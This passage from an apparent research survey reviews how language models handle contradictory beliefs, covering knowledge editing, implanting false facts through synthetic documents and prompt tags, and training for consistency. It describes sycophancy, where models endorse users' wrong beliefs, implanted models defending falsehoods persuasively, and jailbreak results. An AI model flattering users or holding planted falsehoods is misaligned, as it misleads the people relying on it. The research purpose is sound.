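The correct answer loses more of its share when the model can predict which error will appear. Generating the errors with a fixed formula makes no difference if the model can't learn the formula. In the learnable version, the correct answer still had about twice the probability of the particular error in the text, so a share below 50% does not mean that the false answer was more probable. The lower share might reflect a shift toward the false system or less confidence in the arithmetic, and Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to tell which.

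#### Why Krestnikov withdrew the compression explanation

Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour correct answers because a correct system is easier to compress. If that were the reason, a false system should lose more probability as its description grows longer. Two experiments seemed to confirm this, but both results disappeared when Krestnikov counted all the possible errors.

The first experiment increased the number of false rules from one to ten and chose one at random for each problem. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 90%, but only because the extra rules split the probability of false answers among more answers. The correct answer's share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%.

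In the second experiment, a single rule added an error to the product of two numbers. The error came from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 values. When the correct answer was compared only with the wrong answer in the corpus, its share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. When it was compared with all the wrong answers the table could produce, its share did not rise (55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%). Models that had not learned the table were spreading probability over its entries. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments and a possible interpretation of the results, but no longer as a mechanism the experiments measured.

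The table with one value is also an exception to the main result. It adds the same error every time, so its false rule is consistent, yet models still favoured the correct answer (55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest). The rule corrupts only the first multiplication, and the rest of the solution is correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this preference, so it would be too strong to conclude that pretraining never disfavours a consistent falsehood.

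### Consistent authors can produce inconsistent majorities

Even if every author in a corpus is consistent, a model that follows the majority on each claim can contradict itself. Suppose three authors write about whether a drug works, whether it is safe, and whether it both works and is safe.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
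| Share answering yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Even if no author contradicts themselves, a model that gives the majority answer to each question can say that a drug works and that it is safe, but deny that it is both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, propose it as one explanation for the contradictions in language models.

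The dilemma can arise even when the model's probabilities are coherent. A single distribution that gives each author's view a weight of one third produces 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so no Dutch book is possible. The contradiction appears when the model turns those probabilities into yes-or-no answers. The dilemma also can't explain the earlier share example, in which the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to 110%, because the dilemma requires at least three claims that can't all be true together, even though any two can.

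Betz and Richardson tested their explanation on 120 simulated societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, like a list of tennis players ordered by height, and wrote short texts about it in an artificial language. The researchers trained a separate small model on each society's texts. They then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and treated the probability the model gave each word as its degree of belief.

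For claims that most authors wrote about, the models' beliefs were close to the share of authors who agreed. Some models violated up to a fifth of the tested constraints on a consistent ranking, such as that A is taller than C if A is taller than B and B is taller than C. Models tended to have more violations when their authors' combined views did too, with a correlation of 0.54. This accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so something else probably contributed.

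Their test is also stricter than probabilistic coherence. Suppose three authors rank the players A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from tallest to shortest. Two thirds of them then agree that A is taller than B, that B is taller than C, and that C is taller than A. Betz and Richardson count this as a violation, because for three claims that can't all be true, they require the two lowest degrees of belief to add up to no more than 1. Here they add up to 1.33, although the average of the three rankings is again a coherent distribution. (The same averaging can produce cycles in preferences.)

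Other violations may be more serious. Inconsistency was higher for corpora whose authors left some consequences of their beliefs unstated, and the models may not have inferred those consequences. Betz and Richardson's follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), directly tested whether pretrained models' degrees of belief follow the rules of probability. The degrees of belief did not meet the combined standards of logic and probability, even though each model had learned from consistent texts.

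### Training a model on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson's remedy has the model work out consequences of its beliefs and then learn from them. They base it on reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of gradually adjusting beliefs until they support one another. At each of 600 steps, the model starts from sentences it rates as very likely and writes texts that continue them. The procedure keeps the texts the model rates as most probable, hides the relation words in their sentences, and trains the model to fill them in.

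In one group of societies, this reduced violations from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original corpus produced no comparable improvement. Many models lost confidence at first, but their beliefs became more definite again as the contradictions declined, so lower confidence alone does not explain why they became more consistent.

The remedy probably works because the training texts contain arguments. A model that has learned to write "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C" can apply the pattern to its own beliefs and write a conclusion to which it had assigned a low probability. Betz and Richardson found such sentences in the models' texts. Training on an unlikely sentence produces a large loss and so changes the weights a lot, which means that the conclusions that conflict most with the model's beliefs have the most effect.

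This is coherence pressure in the functional sense, because conflicts between beliefs cause the changes. It arises from the ordinary loss on missing words, without an added penalty for inconsistency. But the self-training loop is essential, because the original texts express their authors' beliefs rather than the model's, so training on more of them does not expose the model to the consequences of its own beliefs. In the 2023 follow-up, continued self-training also helped the model update related beliefs in response to a new piece of evidence, which ordinary finetuning on a false fact may not do.

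The experiments don't show which contradictory beliefs a model should give up. The simulated societies had no true ranking for the models to discover, so greater consistency is not evidence of greater accuracy. Betz and Richardson also caution that the artificial language is extremely simple and that the remedy may not transfer to models of natural language.

### Code and mathematics

The choice of pretraining text can affect consistency in natural-language models. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. A model that is better at solving problems can look more consistent because it gives more right answers, so they wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. Models with further pretraining on code and mathematics were more consistent,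 but greater size alone did not make models more consistent.

A likely reason is that a model that loses track of earlier statements in such text will mispredict many later tokens. A program that sets a variable to 5 will normally treat it as 5 until something changes it, and each line of a proof depends on earlier ones. In a corpus of opinion pieces, a claim in one article is much less useful for predicting what another will claim.

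However, the models trained on code and mathematics also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent answers are not necessarily directly linked. Their test also concerns a single growing context, where earlier text helps predict what follows, so the loss can reward consistency directly. Each program keeps track of its own variables, so training on programs gives a model no comparable reason to make two separate conversations agree.

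## What happens when training adds a fact that contradicts others

Pretraining data contains contradictory claims from the start, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether one of a model's beliefs changed because of another. Researchers can test this more directly by changing one belief in a trained model and checking whether related beliefs change too. If some process in the weights reconciles beliefs, training a model on a new fact should also make it believe what follows from that fact and stop believing what conflicts with it.

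### Edits that change one fact and little else

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that an edit should cause. For example, a model that learns that Lionel Messi now plays for Inter Miami should also change its answer about where he lives. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,000 edits and tested three methods of rewriting a fact in a model's weights. The methods changed the fact but often failed to update other facts that follow from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edited models did worst on questions that combined the new fact with another one, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance fell further with each extra step.

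*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes that an edit to one fact tends to spread to another when the two have similar gradients, meaning that training on either fact would push the weights in a similar direction. That similarity depends on where the network stores the facts, so an edit can spread to an unrelated or even contradictory fact and miss one that logically follows.

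Models also failed to reverse what they had learned. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" could not say who Bob's wife was. Later models still fail in this way. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on one-way statements, mixed with many others shown in both directions, and the model answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. When the training sometimes made the model fill in the first name too, it reversed 45% of facts about fictional celebrities. But a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The model had apparently stored the reverse as a separate fact, so its two answers agreed without any link between them. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues,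 2026) changed the training data and reached 50% accuracy on reversed questions in a model with a billion weights.

Later work on multi-step questions has found similar results. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that a model can memorise a new fact about which country Sydney is in and still fail to use it when asked for the capital of Sydney's country. Training for longer after the model had memorised the fact helped only in some cases. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found that when correct facts in the prompt conflicted with a model's knowledge, they often helped little with multi-step reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

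An edit can also change many beliefs that it should leave alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained four recent models on false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then retested facts the models had previously known, up to five links away from the edited fact. Two facts are linked if they share an entity. Their figures imply that the models now got about 36% of these facts wrong.

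When a model gets other facts wrong after training on false ones, the cause can be general damage to its knowledge rather than reconciliation. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 100 false facts, without any safeguard against forgetting, and then asked about facts that had no entity in common with them. It got 90% of the answers wrong, although it had known them all before. A conflict between beliefs can hardly explain errors about unrelated subjects.

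### Implanting a belief with thousands of documents

Synthetic document finetuning, a more thorough method, trains a model on generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Facts | Example | What the claim contradicts |
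|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Assad government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and repairs its own cracks | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge |

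For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. Language models then generated 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages for training. They compared this method with two others. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, an algorithm called AlphaEdit rewrote associations in a single layer of the network.

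One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). Slocum and colleagues tested how far such a belief spreads with three kinds of request:

- **Downstream tasks** require the fact in practical work. For the cake fact, the model might write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
- **Causal questions** ask about a consequence without mentioning the fact, such as the safety rules that a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
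- **Fermi estimates** are rough calculations that depend on the fact only through several steps. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and synthetic documents both produced beliefs that affected answers to all three kinds of request, although models used egregiously false facts less in the practical tasks. Mechanistic editing mostly failed to do this. With synthetic documents, the false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

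### How implanted beliefs respond to a conflict

The methods' results differed more when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This greatly reduced the prompted models' belief in the false fact but barely affected the models trained on documents. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The models trained on documents usually kept their false beliefs, except for some of the egregious ones, and often tried to persuade Claude.

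In the Kansas example, 59% of voters had in reality rejected the amendment, but the training documents reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When the opponent objected that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law immediately, the model defended its claim by replying that rural turnout had been unexpectedly high and that the vote had triggered a ban that courts had previously blocked. Both details came from the description on which its training documents were based.

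Slocum and colleagues also confronted models with outside facts that contradicted the implanted belief. The models kept the belief, and often replied vaguely that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding" and treated both claims as true. This is strong evidence against a general tendency to repair contradictions, because the conflict was stated explicitly in the context.

Implanted beliefs were more brittle when they were egregiously false. One model was trained to believe that doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to an eighth, when it actually cuts the force to a quarter. This inverse-cube law conflicts with almost everything a model has read about orbits, since under it a slightly disturbed planet would spiral into the Sun or escape. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to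 critique a text that stated it. Training had added a belief without removing the one it contradicted, and the type of question determined which one the model used.

Longer reasoning rarely led a model to reject a false fact added by training. Slocum and colleagues implanted six such facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and prompted it to think critically and look for contradictions with its other knowledge. They varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. Its verdict changed partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it described 350°F as the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

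In the few cases where the model changed its answer, it usually switched to the truth if the implanted claim was egregiously false, and to the implanted claim if it was more plausible. This is consistent with the model sometimes weighing a claim against its other knowledge, but the changes were too rare to reconcile much. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little reason to question firmly held beliefs, and future training could change that.

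New evidence reduced belief in the implanted fact much more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search result that presented the implanted fact as true had a similar effect in the opposite direction on a model that had never been trained on that fact. The models were probably deferring to authoritative text in their context, whichever side it supported.

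The model's internal activity also varied with plausibility. A standard truth probe rated most implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except in the egregious class. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the probe may have picked up on the unusually high number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

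### Whether the model or the documents did the integrating

The spread of plausible beliefs has two possible explanations. The model may have inferred what a new claim implied and adjusted its other beliefs to fit, or the documents may have stated enough of the implications that the model only had to learn them.

Much of the evidence suggests that models learn a new fact's consequences from the training documents rather than working them out themselves. Slocum and colleagues wrote detailed descriptions of each new fact partly to specify its consequences in advance, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length under inverse-cube gravity. They also compared sets of 40,000 documents that differed in diversity. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on more diverse documents, but much worse on indirect ones.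 If the models had been deriving the consequences themselves, paraphrases should have been nearly enough.

Some of the answers also reuse the training material closely. One implanted claim is that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the model trained on this claim repeated the invented researchers, the 14 million trades and the 23% improvement in prediction from the original description. The claim did spread to a related question, but the answer required little inference. Training on one subject also makes a model mention that subject more often. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a prefix reduced this effect but did not remove it.

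Other results are harder to explain by copying. The documents were all in English, but the beliefs appeared equally strongly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models also applied them in programming tasks that looked nothing like the documents. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted how well training would implant it, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests, so a model's existing beliefs affect what it can learn.

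That last result and the brittleness of egregious facts are the closest these experiments come to showing coherence pressure. But egregious claims conflict with more of a model's other beliefs than plausible ones do, and the pretraining text also contradicts them directly and often. A model that had memorised "350°F" from thousands of recipes would resist "450°F" even if it never checked either number against its other beliefs.

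A better test would leave one kind of consequence out of the documents and then check whether the model had inferred it. Developers who want the model to integrate a new fact tend to include its consequences in the training data. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that puts each new fact in a story and trains the model on generated questions that combine the fact with older knowledge.

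### Beliefs that a prompt can switch on

In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues labeled every document as synthetic and designed to make a model believe something false. This weakened only the egregious beliefs. They also trained on conversations in which they told the model, in the system prompt, that the facts were false but that it must pretend otherwise. After they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the facts at all, because it had learned to make a claim in one context without believing it in others.

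In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and hundreds of documents for most of them. During training, each document followed a tag containing its fact. They then put new facts in the tag and measured the "belief rate", the share of answers in which the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

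Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 before training to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, a trained model wrote in its reasoning that it "remembered" this date, assumed the current year was 2023, and calculated an age of 28 years.

These beliefs held up less well under push-back than beliefs implanted one at a time, but better than those of an ordinary model given the same prompt. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether a claim was accurate, then objected twice, the second time citing authoritative references. A belief counted as held only if the model asserted it both at the start and after both objections. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, narrowed the gap with models trained separately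 on each fact but didn't close it. It may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the tag.

To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it makes more likely. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. The trained model therefore shows little internal sign of a conflict between the prompt and what it learned in pretraining.

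The model still has the old knowledge, however, and uses it when the tag is absent. One set of weights can thus support opposite beliefs in two conversations, and neither belief appears to correct the other. The training loss rewards this when a cue in the context shows which claim comes next.

To get this separation, Sutradhar and Roger had to add ordinary conversations with an empty tag, an irrelevant tag or no tag to the training data. When they trained on the documents alone, the model gave answers consistent with the false facts 56% of the time even with no tag in the prompt. Learning rates higher than the one they chose also made the false beliefs carry over into untagged conversations. Shared weights can therefore make a model's answers agree across contexts by accident, even when those answers are false.

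It is less clear that larger models change their beliefs in this way. Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of the tagged facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It seems to have mostly treated the tag as an instruction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same concern about synthetic documents in general, since a belief implanted with them may still be role-play or depend on the context.

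### Beliefs that spread from a character's reactions

In all these experiments, the training text states the new belief outright. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can acquire a belief from reactions that only imply it. They relied on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a person's core belief about themselves shapes their immediate thoughts, coping, memory and explanations of events.

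Wu and colleagues chose three pairs of core beliefs: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 brief reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief. They trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, on one belief at a time.

The models then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. A model's choice was the reply with the highest average log-probability per token. The main results cover 60 items on topics that the training questions had not covered, such as general statements about oneself, coping and memory. On these items, models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, up from 16.7% before training.

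Wu and colleagues checked several simpler explanations:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any finetuning has this effect | Train three models on neutral replies to the same situations | Training on a belief raised its share by 19 to 22 points more on average |
| The test replies resemble the training replies | Look at the third of items where the matching reply had the least advantage in similarity | The share still rose by 15 points, compared with 39 for the most similar third |
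| Some reactions give the belief away | Train only on the half that made the belief harder to infer | The effect was smaller overall but spread in about the same proportion |
| The model only became more negative or positive | Compare the three beliefs of the same tone | The trained belief received 46% to 52% of those choices, against 33% by chance |

The last check has an exception. Training on "unlovable" raised "worthless" by 13.7 points and "unlovable" itself by only 9.5.

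The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on "incapable" were 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions than models trained on "capable". When they had to answer, the two versions got almost the same number right, so their knowledge was about the same. On questions where both versions knew the answer, the "incapable" one declined to answer about three to six times as often.

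This is better evidence of integration than the cake example, because very few of the training reactions contained the kinds of statement that the test items required. The models may have learned from human text which attitudes tend to go together, so that a few hundred reactions were enough to identify the kind of person speaking. But the result shows a belief spreading rather than a conflict being resolved, because none of the six beliefs dominated the models' answers before training, so the new one had little to displace.

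Wu and colleagues mixed conflicting beliefs by replacing some of the reactions with ones written from another belief. This weakened the target belief by 6.2 points more than adding neutral reactions did. Averaging over the training data would produce the same result without any process that chooses between the beliefs.

The new belief's effect also depended little on the situation. Some replies are more probable than others in any situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted this general preference in Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They did not test whether contrary evidence would change the belief. The "incapable" models could still answer as many questions as the "capable" ones, but nothing in their training compared that ability with what they had learned to say about themselves.

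## How post-training pushes models toward or away from consistency

Developers choose the examples and rewards used in post-training, so they can put direct pressure on a model to be consistent by comparing its answers and rewarding it when they are consistent with each other. Most post-training rewards something else, such as a pleasing reply or a correct solution, and any effect on consistency is incidental.

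### Training on the consequences of a model's own statements

An early form of direct pressure came from Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from it. Starting from a seed statement, the model writes some statements that the seed implies and some that contradict it, then estimates how likely each one is to be true. An algorithm looks for the most probable way to label them all true or false without breaking any of the logical relations:

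$$T^* = \arg\max_T\; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is a statement, $t_j$ is its label, and $c(T)$ is 1 if the labels are consistent with every implication and contradiction and 0 otherwise. The researchers then finetune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model gives 0.2 to the implied statement that the UK is famous for country music, and 0.9 to the contradictory statement that country music comes from the United States. If the seed is labelled true, the implied statement must be true and the contradictory one false, so the product of the probabilities is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is labelled false, the other two can take their likelier labels, and the product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The algorithm therefore rejects the seed, although the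 model alone would have accepted it.

Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as that the actor Zendaya was raised in the US or in Scotland. Training reduced the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true from 34.4% to 19.2%. Most of this improvement did not depend on comparing statements, because training only on seed statements that the model already rated as probable reduced the share to 20.4%. Judging from the reported accuracies, the model also called both claims false more often after training, in 27.6% of pairs rather than 18.4%. This is an error but not a contradiction, since Zendaya could have grown up in neither country. Part of the apparent gain in coherence was therefore a shift toward answering "false".

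The logical check seems to have mattered more for accuracy. On a larger set of claims, the model was right 83.5% of the time with the check and 77.5% without it.

The method also helped the model draw conclusions from new facts, to a limited extent. After ordinary finetuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name the mother's child in only 2.2% of cases. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%, but accuracy on reversed questions about people and their descriptions was only 10.7% and 15.7%. With ten new facts, the best version answered 41.7% of multi-step questions correctly, but with 1,000 facts the best result was 15.4%. Akyürek and colleagues used only one layer of implications, so the procedure would usually miss a contradiction that takes several steps to derive. Betz and Richardson's self-training has the same general design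 but doesn't explicitly search for contradictions.

### Giving the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue

Direct pressure can also target a single kind of inconsistency. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore parts of a prompt that should make no difference. A "clean" prompt might ask what 2 + 2 is, and its "wrapped" version might add that the user likes the answer 5. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers the clean prompt. The researchers then train it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt, with the ordinary loss on each token:

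$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \ln p_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{wrapped}}\big), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The weights before training are $\theta_0$. A second method, activation consistency training, compares the model's internal activity $h$ instead of its answers, at each layer $l$ and at each token $t$ of the ending that the two prompts share:

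$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2$$

Both methods made models much less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. They worked about equally well, with little or no loss of accuracy on unmodified questions. But the suggested answers in these tests were always wrong, so a model that had learned to reject any suggestion would also have scored well.

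Training on outputs worked better than training on activations against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. It cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two jailbreak tests and two tests of harmless requests, the model trained on outputs had a jailbreak success rate of 5.7% and answered 75.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 38.1% and 88.3% for the model trained on activations.

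As output training made Gemma 3 4B's answers to the two prompts more alike, its internal activity on them became less similar. A model can evidently learn to give matching answers without processing the prompts in the same way, so matching answers are weak evidence of a shared belief.

The training target is the model's own response to the clean prompt, whether or not that response was right. Irpan and colleagues point out that this could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only the jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean prompt. The loss also covers only two versions of the same request, so it would not push the model to give compatible answers when asked whether a share price will rise and whether it will not.

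### Asking one question many times

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, study an even narrower kind of consistency, between a model's successive answers to the same question. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to write long lists of answers to multiple-choice questions. Before each new answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to every option. Let $\theta_n$ be these probabilities after $n$ answers, $A_1$ to $A_n$. The condition they test is that the expected later belief equals the current one:

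$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n\big] = \theta_n$$

The belief may move after each answer, but it must not move in a predictable direction. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

For example, suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%. If it writes A, the probability of A rises to 80%, and if it writes B, the probability of A falls to 40%. The expected next probability of A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, which is four points too high. (A fall to 30% would have satisfied the condition.) If the model traded at these probabilities, a trader could make a Dutch book against it by buying a bet on A for 0.60 and, for 0.16, a second bet that pays 0.40 if the model writes B next. After the model answers, the trader sells the first bet back at its new price. If the model wrote A, the trader receives 0.80. If it wrote B, the trader receives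 0.40 from each bet. The two bets cost 0.76, so the profit is 0.04 in both cases.

Kim and colleagues found that average probabilities drifted markedly over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Adding a few "seed" answers to the prompt, sampled from the model separately, removed much of this drift. The researchers compare the early answers to the burn-in phase of a simulation, the initial results that statisticians discard, and suggest that the model has a coherent belief it can't express immediately.

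The accuracy results make that interpretation doubtful. When Llama wrote its lists without seed answers, the answer favoured in its list was correct for 50% of questions on a test of common sense, compared with 78% when it was asked directly. So settling down did not lead it to more accurate beliefs, or even return it to the ones it started with. The unusual format may be partly responsible, because Llama was prompted to give 100 answers, each drawn independently of the earlier ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would not have changed its probabilities.

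To remove the drift, Kim and colleagues finetuned the models to make their early predictions match their later ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\Big[H\big(\text{stopgrad}(\hat p^{(k_2)}),\; \hat p^{(k_1)}\big)\Big]$$

In this self-consistency loss, $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the model's estimated distribution for the answer $k$ places ahead, averaged over several simulated continuations. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the second distribution equals the first. "Stopgrad" holds the later distribution fixed, so that training moves the early prediction toward it. The researchers compared predictions up to six places ahead. They also proved that if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every such pair of distributions is at most $\varepsilon$, the remaining violation of the martingale condition is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

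The training used only questions from the common-sense test, but it also reduced drift on general knowledge and school science. Llama's accuracy stayed about the same as with direct questions. With five seed answers, its calibration error was lower than with direct questions on all three tests, but with one seed answer it was lower on only one.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loss stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true. A model that always gave every option the same probability would minimise it. *From Drift to Coherence* also defines coherence for one question at a time. A model could give 60% to an event and 50% to its negation at every step without violating the martingale condition for either question.

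### Learning from an ideal Bayesian

Bayesian fine-tuning trains a model to copy an agent whose beliefs are already coherent. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that Qiu and colleagues had trained this way on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The assistant must infer the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price from these choices. An ideal Bayesian updates its beliefs about those preferences by Bayes' rule after each choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. The paper compares a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations with one trained on the flights that users actually preferred.

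On new cases, the Bayes-trained model's recommendations matched the ideal Bayesian's 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true answers. Some of this 15-point gap arises because only the Bayes-trained model was trained to match the ideal Bayesian, whose guesses are sometimes wrong. The two training targets differ somewhat because the best recommendation under uncertainty may be a flight that no user would choose. If an assistant doesn't know whether a user cares only about price or only about stops, a fairly cheap flight with one stop could have the highest expected utility, even though the first kind of user would pick the cheapest flight and the second would pick the direct one. Training on true answers never rewards the model for recommending that compromise.

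The internal evidence is less open to this objection. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then replaced that activity with patterns typical of other beliefs. They measured how often the recommendation changed, or stayed the same, as the new belief required. The Bayes-trained model scored 77% and the other 52%, close to chance. They also fed the estimated beliefs into an exact expected-utility calculation. This barely improved on the Bayes-trained model's own recommendations (86% against 84%). It raised the other model's score from 69% to 78%, so that model had relevant information that it wasn't fully using.

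The Bayes-trained model and the model trained on true answers both recommended flights just as well when the researchers shuffled the order of the evidence. Coherence requires this insensitivity to order, and training on true answers was enough to produce it here. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave other tasks to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the Bayes-trained model became more coherent about anything besides flights.

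### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Rewarding a model for pleasing people can push it away from consistency. Suppose half of its users believe that a drug works and half believe that it doesn't, and each user rates only their own conversation, giving 1 to a reply that agrees with them and 0 to any other. A model that always takes the same position scores 0.5 on average, while one that agrees with every user scores 1. Raters who value truth weaken this incentive, but they remove it only if they value truth at least as much as agreement.

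Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong, is common in real models. According to Irpan and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that it increases with model size and with instruction tuning, which is post-training on examples of instructions being followed. A sycophantic model contradicts itself mostly across conversations with different users, where no rater can see the contradiction. It can also become inconsistent within a conversation, since agreeing with a user who objects can mean dropping an earlier answer.

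### Stable characters and reasons

Developers also train models to have a particular character, which could make their answers more consistent even if no training loss compares those answers with each other. A model that applies the same values and opinions with everyone should give answers that agree more often. In Gupta and colleagues' test with opposing prompts, the Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a written constitution, scored highest, but the test can't show which part of their training was responsible.

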